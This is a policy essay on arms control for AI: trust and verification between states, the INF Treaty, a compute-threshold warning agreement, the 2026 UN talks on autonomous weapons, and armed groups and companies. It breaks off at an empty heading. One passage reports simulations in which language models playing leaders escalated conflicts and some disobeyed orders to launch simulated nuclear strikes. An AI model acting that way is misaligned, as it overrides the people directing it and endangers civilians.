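# Arms control for AI and the role of trust when states are not the only participants in conflict

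## What arms control agreements between states have rested on

Arms control is agreed or tacit restraint in developing, holding, transferring or using weapons. It can work between enemies, as it did in the best-known agreements. The modern idea dates from around 1960, when American strategists looked for ways to make nuclear war with the Soviet Union less likely without first needing better relations between the two countries. The treaties that followed bound governments, which owned the missiles and stocks of poison gas and commanded the people who handled them.

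Artificial intelligence and cheap drones unsettle that arrangement by putting some of the means of force in the hands of non-state actors, such as armed groups, criminal networks, companies and individuals. Analysts disagree about how to respond to the loss of conditions that the older agreements relied on. Some would still work through agreements between states, while others want the leading powers to keep the most advanced AI from everyone else. A third camp would bind armed groups and companies directly, and a fourth puts little faith in agreements and relies on defence and deterrence.

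### The forms arms control takes

The most widely used definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they write that military relations with a potential enemy involve "strong elements of mutual interest" in avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. This definition does not require fewer weapons. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) left open whether the United States should negotiate with its enemies for more arms, fewer arms or different kinds. A missile that can survive a surprise attack, for example, gives its owner less reason to fire first.

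Some treaties cap numbers. The Interim Agreement of 1972, a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the American and Soviet totals of long-range missile launchers. Others ban a weapon outright, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only use. Its members promised not to use poison gas in war, but they could go on making it, and several did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars its nuclear-armed members from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", a phrase that covers non-state actors, and bars its other members from acquiring them. Keeping a weapon or capability from spreading to those who lack it is called nonproliferation. Governments also agree on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notices of military exercises, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without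 limiting any weapon.

The legal form of arms control agreements seems to have mattered less than the military value of the weapons. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than a century of attempts and found that governments broke binding treaties in wartime and kept some informal understandings for decades. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War without a formal agreement. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet governments have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements "that states make", which fits their historical cases but excludes non-state actors.

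### What a government's signature has delivered

When a government signed, the other side got four things that had little to do with the wording of the treaty.

Arms control agreements between states have rested first on command, because a promise to hold fire is worth something only if the people with the weapons obey the person who made it. Governments have never had perfect control of this kind. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid the bombing of cities. According to Lamberth and Scharre, that restraint ended after German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which Jervis cites in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* as an example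 of leaders losing control of events. But a government could normally order its missile crews to stand down and expect them to do it.

Arms control agreements have also relied on objects that could be counted. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and judging that evidence. For SALT I, each superpower relied on its own intelligence, because satellites could photograph missile silos. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into factories, though inspections can expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. AI gives inspectors much less to look at. Lamberth and Scharre suggest checking the visible features of a weapon, such as its size and payload, or restricting computing hardware. Restricting hardware is somewhat promising for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning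 computing work done on specialised chips, which fill large buildings. It is much less promising for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

Arms control agreements have also rested on the threat of retaliation. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any one country failed to comply. Such a threat works because everyone knows where to find the violator. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". If that is right, fear of retaliation has done more than conscience or law to make states follow the laws of war.

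Finally, governments expected to go on dealing with each other. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, detailed negotiations or any right of inspection. Schelling considered this genuine arms control because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and that expectation was the main sanction. The arrangement lasted just under three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

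Parties have more reason to keep an agreement when they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose a kept agreement is worth one unit a year to each side, and cheating ends it for good. If there is a 90 percent chance each year that both parties will still exist and be dealing with each other, the future years are worth nine units, and cheating makes sense only for a one-off gain larger than that. If the chance is 50 percent, the future years are worth one unit. A party that expects to win, collapse or change its name within a year or two therefore has much less reason to keep its word, whatever its intentions.

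### Whether any of this needs trust

Trust here means willingness to rely on another party's conduct when nobody can fully check that conduct and the party could do harm by breaking its word. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether arms control needs trust.

Schelling and Halperin thought arms control could do without trust. Schelling wrote that the common interest in avoiding war "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that pretending otherwise might even make it harder to see what the two sides had in common. His models were ancient despots who hated each other but kept the peace by exchanging hostages, drinking wine from the same glass and swapping spies so that each had reliable information about the other. On this account, a workable agreement needs a shared interest, a way to detect violations and the ability to respond to them.

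Jervis observes that classic arms control theory treated states as the main actors and as essentially interchangeable, both frightened and both preferring peace. This assumption is the theory's weak point. If one state is bent on conquest, the two have fewer interests in common, and a measure that would calm a frightened opponent may help an aggressive one. Writing in the Gorbachev years, Jervis also noted that unprecedented progress in arms control had coincided with unprecedented liberalisation inside the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the character of the other government hardly matters.

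The political scientist Andrew Kydd starts from the problem that a peaceful state cannot prove its intentions by stating them, because an aggressive one would say the same things. A costly signal can separate the two. This is an action that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. Deep cuts in an army are an example, because they hurt a state that plans to conquer its neighbours more than one that only wants to be left alone. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

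In a simplified version of the reasoning, a peaceful state gains 1 from a kept agreement, gains nothing from cheating or from having no agreement, and loses *k* if it is betrayed. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other side is also peaceful and will therefore cooperate. The expected value of cooperating is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the loss from betrayal would equal the gain from a kept agreement, the state has to be more than 50 percent sure that the other side will cooperate. If the loss would be four times the gain, it has to be more than 80 percent sure.

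This is why two peaceful states can stay stuck in an arms race, and why the advice on building trust is usually to start small. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, a study that draws on social psychology, recommends step-by-step agreements in which each side tests the other's good faith at limited risk. But the steps cannot be too small, because an aggressor will also make a first concession that gives up very little, then wait for a better moment to cheat.

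Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks costly signals are not enough. The receiver has to recognise them as costly, and people who already see the other side as an enemy are good at explaining them away. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that face-to-face meetings between leaders can overcome this by creating a bond in which each leader stops calculating the risk of betrayal and comes to care about the other's security.

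The reviewers in Jervis, Stein and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-4* (2019) admired Wheeler's book but doubted how widely its argument applies. Only one of its three cases, the United States and the Soviet Union, ended with both a bond between leaders and an agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other at Lahore, but Pakistan's generals wrecked the result. Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers, added the case of Egypt and Israel, which Wheeler had left out. Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, but Sadat's visit to Israel convinced most of Israel's senior leaders that Egypt's intentions had changed. The peace that followed two years of hard bargaining has lasted for decades. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un professed confidence in each other when they met in Singapore and Hanoi, but agreed on nothing of substance at the second meeting. On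 this evidence, a bond between leaders looks neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement, though it may well help.

### "Trust, but verify": the INF Treaty

The three accounts give different explanations of the same event. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty also allowed each side's inspectors to live on the other's territory. Reagan summed it up with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which leaves open whether verification makes up for a lack of trust or whether a government has to trust its rival a little before it will let the inspectors in.

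Schelling and Halperin's work suggests explaining the INF Treaty by each side's interests. According to the historian Stephan Kieninger, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed that an arms build-up had to come first, because Moscow had no reason to give up its SS-20 missiles until NATO deployed missiles of its own in 1983. After that, each side had something to trade, and inspection let each check that the other complied. Interests explain the bargain well, but they explain less well why the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection after long resisting it, or why Moscow gave up so much more than it got in return during the final year of negotiations.

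Kydd thinks those lopsided concessions are the explanation. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In June he agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe. All of this was politically difficult at home. When Gorbachev had accepted inspections of conventional forces the year before, the General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB all objected, and the chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason". A leader planning to exploit the West would hardly have provoked that opposition. However, Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, looked at nine Soviet cases and disputes the idea that political sacrifice alone makes reassurance believable.

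Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that Gorbachev was willing to go first because his view of Reagan changed at the summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. Admitting inspectors exposed both the Soviet state and Gorbachev personally, and in their account he accepted this because he believed Reagan would not take advantage of it. Trust therefore had to come before verification. They reject the objection that a failing economy left Gorbachev little choice, because his main rivals for the leadership in 1985 faced the same economy and would probably have chosen confrontation.

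That reply is reasonable, but the evidence for personal trust relies on memoirs and diaries, and Wheeler and colleagues report one case where a memoir differs from the record made at the time. Gorbachev's memoir calls an April 1987 meeting with Shultz a "milestone", but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex. The big concessions on inspection still came afterwards. It seems that Gorbachev needed some confidence that Washington would not exploit the Soviet moves, and that this confidence could survive considerable irritation. Wheeler and colleagues also concede that, without strict inspection, trust between the two men could not have overcome doubts about the treaty in either government.

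Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. The leaders who had trusted each other had also left office long before the United States withdrew in August 2019, after accusing Russia of fielding a missile that the treaty banned.

Wheeler and colleagues distinguish two things a leader has to believe about a counterpart: that the other means well and that the other can deliver. In 1987 Gorbachev worried more about the second, because Reagan had lost the Senate and was weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal. This worry applies with more force to a militia commander whose lieutenants may leave. It arises under every one of these accounts, because a hostage exchange, a costly signal or a summit handshake is useless if the counterpart cannot control the weapons.

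### Direction as software

Governments' hold on organised violence rested partly on hardware and partly on direction capability, which is the ability to find targets, plan an operation and steer weapons or software through it. For most of the twentieth century, this ability required an institution. An air raid needed an intelligence service to locate the target, a staff to plan the route and trained crews to fly it. Even then, a raid could go badly wrong, as it did when bombs fell on London in August 1940. A group that got hold of a few aircraft would still have lacked most of what it needed for a raid.

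AI software can now do part of the work of navigators and analysts, so its buyers do not need to spend years training them. *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024) describes Ukrainian drones and their operators using AI to avoid obstacles and identify potential targets, while other models help predict where to strike. (Mark Milley was the highest-ranking American military officer, and Eric Schmidt ran Google.) The equivalent in computer networks is an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

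It is less clear how much of the institution the software can replace. Ukraine is a state with an army, allies and a large stream of intelligence, so its experience is weak evidence of what forty people with the same programs could do. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is about the institutional setting of military automation, which a small group lacks. Someone still has to supply good data, decide what counts as a target and keep the machines running. AI probably makes operations easier for everyone to direct, but removes the need for organisation only in simpler ones.

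### Which supports weaken, and for whom

The state monopoly, in which only governments hold or can license the most destructive means of force, was always partial. Rifles and explosives have always circulated outside government control, rulers have hired mercenaries, and insurgents in Afghanistan outlasted the Soviet and then the American army. Lamberth and Scharre mention papal bans on the crossbow and early regulations on firearms as attempts by political leaders to suppress weapons that threatened their power. But governments did hold the most destructive weapons nearly alone, and the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons dealt with those. The difficulty comes when weapons and skills closer to that level of destructiveness reach actors who cannot offer what a government offered by signing a treaty.

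An armed group is an organised force that fights outside a state's regular military. A proxy is an armed or hacking group that a state supplies, funds or steers.

| | Command | Objects to count | Address for retaliation | Long relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group | Partial; factions break away | Weak; small arms hidden among civilians | Good if it holds territory, otherwise poor | Weak if it expects to win or collapse soon |
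| Proxy | Disputed; sponsor and group can disown each other | Partial; supplied weapons leave a trail | Poor; retaliation may hit the wrong party | Mostly through the sponsor |
| Criminal network | Loose | Weak | Poor | Weak; it can dissolve and regroup |
| Company | Strong over staff, weak over customers | Good for data centres, poor for copied models | Good; it has offices, assets and a home government | Strong |
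| Individual or small group | Strong | Almost none | Poor until someone identifies them | Almost none |

There will be exceptions. An armed group that has governed a province for ten years has towns and a reputation to lose, and it may make a better partner than an unstable government. Proxies undermine treaties because a state can formally comply while a group it sponsors does what the treaty forbids. Companies are the most like states, with the major difference that a company cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so its later promises about how people use the model mean little. States' own AI agents raise a related problem within governments, which may control autonomous software less reliably than they control a missile crew.

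In their Foreign Affairs article *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie raise the possibility that companies or small groups could take over functions that now belong to states. The Digital Speaker's *AI at War*, a commentator's summary, describes the corporate part of this idea as private corporations overshadowing nation-states. The Foreign Affairs article also warns that if AI systems became practically independent political and military entities, the old balance of power would give way to "a new, uncharted disequilibrium". *The AI Power Paradox* similarly claims that AI threatens the status of nation-states as the world's primary geopolitical actors. In an earlier article, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison had asked whether AI might let small groups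 make viruses that kill on a scale once reserved for great powers.

There is little evidence yet for these forecasts, though the corporate version has a precedent. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) compares today's AI companies with the East India Company, which won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and ruled much of India for more than a century. The column acknowledges that no AI company has a quarter of a million people under arms, but adds that drones might make such numbers unnecessary. So far, the companies have influence and defence work. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and joined the arms maker Anduril to counter enemy drones. Anthropic has refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons and has fought the Pentagon over that refusal.

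Companies acting as states would affect arms control quite differently from small private groups. A company that governed and defended a population would have most of what has made a government's signature valuable: forces under its command, property to inspect, a known location, and a long-term future at stake. Other powers could threaten it and bargain with it, as Indian rulers and European governments did with the East India Company. A few dozen people with capable software and a workshop would have almost none of these features, and they could do serious harm without taking over any state function.

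## The case for agreements between states

Governments still own or license most of the force that AI could direct. They command the armies, navies and air forces, and the data centres that train frontier models are on some government's territory. An armed group can buy drones and download an open-weight model, but it cannot build a warship or train a frontier model. An agreement among governments could therefore cover most of the danger even if nobody else signed it.

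A government can also commit people who took no part in the talks. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. But these companies have to obey the law where they operate. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to China. As Lamberth and Scharre explain, the rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American equipment, so they bound firms that had no say in them.

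Cold War agreements show that enemies can restrain each other. Whether governments can do the same with AI depends on what made some of those agreements last.

### Why some agreements held and others failed

Lamberth and Scharre divide the causes into desirability (whether governments want restraint) and feasibility (whether they can achieve it). Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising governments think it is. Bullets that leave glass in the body, where X-rays cannot find it, cause great suffering and give armies no special advantage, so governments lose little by giving them up.

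Autonomous weapons are very useful, and many militaries see AI as a "game-changing" technology. The moral case against these weapons is clearest when the target is a person. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people therefore has better prospects than a ban on those that target tanks and warships. Frontier models have commercial as well as military value, and the harm they might do is harder to picture. Governments are unlikely to give them up but may accept measures that make surprises less likely.

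A workable agreement first needs a clear rule. Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it, so Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres, which used canisters, was technically allowed. A ban on all AI would be an even worse rule, because nobody can say exactly which software counts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts meeting at the United Nations in Geneva, is more precise. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. But the draft permits these weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and conditional rules of this kind have tended to fail. For frontier models,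 a limit on training compute would at least be clear, because it can be stated as a number.

Governments must also be able to keep the rule once fighting starts. In the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but its submarines were vulnerable on the surface even to lightly armed merchant ships. A rule that a person must approve every strike could put armies in a similar position, because a drone that waits for approval may lose to one that does not, and jamming can cut the link to the operator. A rule on declaring large training runs is much easier to keep, since laboratories plan these runs in advance and know roughly how much compute they will use.

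Checking compliance is especially hard for autonomous weapons. A weapon with banned software may look the same as one without it, and a government could install the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, however they work, if governments are worried about swarms that hunt people. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because inspectors could not easily tell which missiles carried nuclear warheads. A broader ban is easier to check, but armies would have to give up more, including the remotely piloted drones that many of them now depend on. Frontier AI training is easier to check than autonomous weapons because it needs so much hardware.

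An agreement is also easier to reach when fewer countries need to join. Most Cold War nuclear limits required agreement between only two superpowers. Many countries can make autonomous weapons, but few can train frontier models, and the United States and China matter most among those few.

Governments have successfully banned some weapons in advance, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, partly because no army yet relied on them. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers didn't require governments to predict the technology, because it covered lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. The chance to act that early on autonomous weapons is disappearing, or may already be gone. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that the leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, often for modest results, so a few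 failed conferences prove little.

By almost all of these measures, frontier training is easier to regulate than autonomous weapons. The exception is the willingness of the governments concerned to regulate it, which is the most important measure.

### A warning agreement for frontier models

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes what a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China might contain in *Proving the Negative* (2026). It would work as follows:

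1. The two governments set a threshold, which is a quantity of computation on the types of chip that the agreement covers. Anyone planning a training run above the threshold has to declare it in advance, and no such run may go ahead without monitoring.
2. Each government passes laws requiring its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them.
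3. A technical secretariat, which the two governments run jointly, receives narrowly specified records of how the chips were used. It compares these with chip inventories and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for managed access, meaning an inspection under conditions that limit what else the inspectors can learn.
5. The governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

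This agreement does not limit how capable a model can be. Each side can train what it likes as long as the other side knows that a large run is coming. Daley accepts that warning is a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but it requires less of each government and reduces the harm from being surprised. The warning has to come early enough for the other government to respond, which it cannot do in time if the secretariat discovers a secret run only after the laboratory has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

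The agreement depends on neither side expecting a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If both expect to keep developing AI, and either could fall behind, each gains from knowing what the other is doing. But if a large enough lead would bring a permanent and decisive advantage, the leading state has good reason not to disclose its progress.

Even a small chance of a lasting monopoly can be enough to keep the leading government out of an agreement. Let *w* be what it gains from reciprocal warning, such as the money it saves by avoiding emergency programmes. Let *M* be the value it places on a lasting monopoly, and *q* the chance that secrecy would turn its present lead into one. If declaring its training runs would remove that chance, the government should join only when *w* is greater than *qM*. If a monopoly would be worth 50 times as much as the warning, a chance of just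 over 2 percent is enough to keep it out. Nobody can measure *q* that precisely, so a government that merely believes its lead is decisive may refuse an agreement that would have served it well.

Daley assumes, without arguing the point, that the two governments have enough in common to make a deal. He thinks that in practice other governments would have to cooperate too, because their countries host relevant chips and cloud services, and a company could split a training run across several countries. On verification, he warns that inspections expose secrets, that better analysis makes spying easier, and that politicians decide how much checking is enough.

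### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding its legal form in advance. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

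The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, shows that governments viewed that success differently. The group's Dutch chair called it "a monumental result" and listed an agreed description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

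The earlier drafts had already become somewhat weaker. The ICRC welcomed the July 2026 version as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The drafters had also dropped a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To show why that rule matters, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it could be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

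In October, Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner. Support for international controls looked broad, with 163 countries voting for a United Nations resolution on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

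But the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so that majority could not overrule the countries that objected. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention has 128 member states and that any of them can hold up a decision. The review conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not settle its content or legal status, and Løvold expects that opponents could use a later meeting to delay its adoption as a binding protocol.

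In September, Russia's delegate had argued that existing law already covers weapons with AI, that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. China was more accommodating in September, when its delegate said it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate everyone could accept.

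The result is a setback for the view that states are the right parties, but does not refute it. If Lamberth and Scharre are right that legal status has made little difference, a non-binding text could still help by settling what each side expects of the other. The Russian position is a bigger obstacle than the missing word "negotiate". If every government chooses its own form of human control, nobody can tell when another government has broken the rule, so the fear of retaliation that sustained earlier agreements would not hold governments to this one. Governments that want a stronger treaty could write one outside the CCW, where no single country could veto it, but they would probably have to do so without Russia and the United States.

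Non-state actors barely feature in these talks. The December 2025 draft does not mention them by name, although some of its rules would apply to them. It covers civil wars as well as wars between states, and it repeats that the laws of war impose obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals". An armed group fighting a civil war is a party to the conflict, so the draft would ban it from using autonomous weapons whose effects it cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, even though it had no part in writing the rule.

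The practical duties in the draft fall on states alone. States should test the weapons, review their legality and train their operators, and they must suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction. Under the draft, states are not to transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But it has no equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transfers to any recipient, so it does not specifically forbid giving an armed group a weapon that meets the legal standard. This gap is surprising, given that the ICRC warned in August that armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

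### Whether confidence-building should come first

Governments that are not ready to limit these weapons can still reduce the danger of misunderstanding one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that it may be too early for arms control in the stricter sense, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. It points to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War as a model for what governments can do in the meantime.

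Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and other uncrewed vessels. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop encounters between their navies from escalating. A new version could establish how an autonomous ship should behave near other vessels and how an armed one should signal that it is about to use more force. Other navies could see whether a ship followed the rules without having to inspect its software, although an update could change its behaviour overnight.

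An agreement between states would be useful because accidents with AI may be unusually hard to explain. After a human error, a government can investigate, say what went wrong and punish someone. Fujimoto and Benz cite the argument that a government whose AI system causes a deadly accident may be unable to explain it convincingly or promise that it will not happen again. The other side may then mistake the accident for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that governments need working channels of communication before they deploy autonomous weapons.

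Confidence-building measures can also prepare the way for stricter agreements. Lamberth and Scharre observe that successful agreements tend to lead to others on related weapons, and they recommend starting with measures that few governments would oppose. But their history also shows that weapons become harder to ban once armies rely on them, which is a reason not to wait. Austria's delegate made a similar complaint in September, saying that another mandate merely to discuss autonomous weapons would not settle the remaining disagreements. Governments should probably pursue confidence-building measures and stricter agreements at the same time. An incidents agreement does not have to wait for a treaty, and governments should not use it as a reason to delay one.

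Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, also argue that AI researchers must help lead this work because diplomats lack the tools they need. Inspectors for the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. No comparable instrument exists for checking whether a military AI system will behave dangerously. Research into the internal workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

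The problem gets worse if governments rely on the models for advice. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These simulations are weak evidence of how a real government would use a model, but they show why a promise from the other side's leaders might not be enough.

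Researchers would have to define which capabilities an agreement forbids, develop inspections that protect secrets, and build tamper-resistant ways to monitor military computing. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the amount of compute is a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Limiting monitoring to military systems would spare civilian companies, but it may be difficult because, as Daley notes, the same cluster of chips may serve scientists, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

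Scientists have worked on verification ahead of a treaty before. Daley describes the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast to take that long again, so Daley recommends short cycles of testing that could start before formal negotiations. Scientists can show what a monitoring system would detect, but governments still have to decide whether to accept it. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the political conditions are poor. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons, and military AI has a similar problem.

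### Those who never sign

Critics object that a treaty between states leaves out the people most likely to ignore it. Fujimoto and Benz's definition of military AI illustrates the problem. It covers the systems that the armed forces of states develop or use, so it excludes an armed group's autonomous drones.

One argument for agreements between states is that most non-state actors depend on things that states control. Under Daley's agreement, governments would require laboratories and cloud providers in their countries to keep records, even though these organizations had signed nothing. An armed group that wanted to train a frontier model would need thousands of advanced chips or a cloud company willing to rent them out. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on large-scale compute can work even if some chips are smuggled, since a few are not enough. Controls on rifles lack this advantage,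 because each smuggled rifle is a usable weapon.

But this protection is temporary. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at classifying images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate applied to a dangerous capability, training a model with that capability would take one-sixteenth as much compute after three years. Groups that cannot train a model may be able to get one sooner. Developers released open equivalents of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, after 14 months, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it with far less compute than training it required. For frontier models, an agreement between states therefore gives governments time to repair weaknesses in their computer networks or prepare for biological attacks.

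An agreement between two states can hold even while both fight armed groups that never signed it, as long as neither state needs the banned weapon to win. That condition is easy to meet for blinding lasers and much harder to meet for autonomous drones. A government whose soldiers face drone attacks from a militia may want autonomous weapons of its own, and a rival across the border will see those weapons even if they are meant only for the militia. Negotiators could reduce the problem by allowing systems that shoot down drones and banning those that target people.

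A treaty between states helps least against small drones that people build from commercial parts and steer with downloaded software. The parts have too many legitimate uses for governments to stop the trade, and the builders need neither a large data centre nor a government's arsenal.

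## The case for the leading powers keeping advanced AI from everyone else

Another response to people who will never sign a treaty is to keep the technology from them. The United States and China would each continue developing AI and would cooperate only on denying the most dangerous systems to others. Neither would have to limit its own forces, the concession that great powers most often refuse.

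"Everyone else" can mean just armed groups and criminals, or can include other governments. Supporters of the approach do not always separate these cases, although denying a model to a terrorist network is much easier to justify than denying it to Brazil or Kenya.

### Why rivals might cooperate

The argument comes from the Cold War. Kissinger and Allison point out that the United States and the Soviet Union, which at their peak had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Both also worried about theft, because terrorists could have used a warhead stolen from one country against a city in the other. Each government therefore had a reason to care how well the other guarded its arsenal. According to Kissinger and Allison, the two governments discussed this danger and told each other how they worked to prevent it.

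Cooperation of this kind needs less trust than a limit on weapons does. A government gains an advantage over its rival if it secretly builds more missiles than a treaty allows, but it endangers itself as well as its rival if it lets terrorists steal a warhead. Each side would therefore guard its weapons even if it expected the other to break every promise.

This reasoning fails when a group threatens only one of the two powers, because the other may be glad to arm it as a proxy. As far as anyone knows, no government has ever given a proxy a nuclear weapon, but many have supplied rifles and missiles. To a sponsor, a model that helps with targeting or hacking may look more like a missile than a nuclear weapon. The two powers' shared interest in withholding AI is strongest for capabilities that would endanger the supplier too. The clearest example is help with making a pandemic virus, which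 would spread across borders.

Kissinger and Allison saw a similar opening for AI in 2023 because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They thought the opening would be brief. They wanted the two presidents to meet privately and explain how each assessed the risks and kept his country's companies from exporting those risks. Scientists from both countries would advise on the next round of talks. In the longer run, they hoped for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

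### Chips, weights and access

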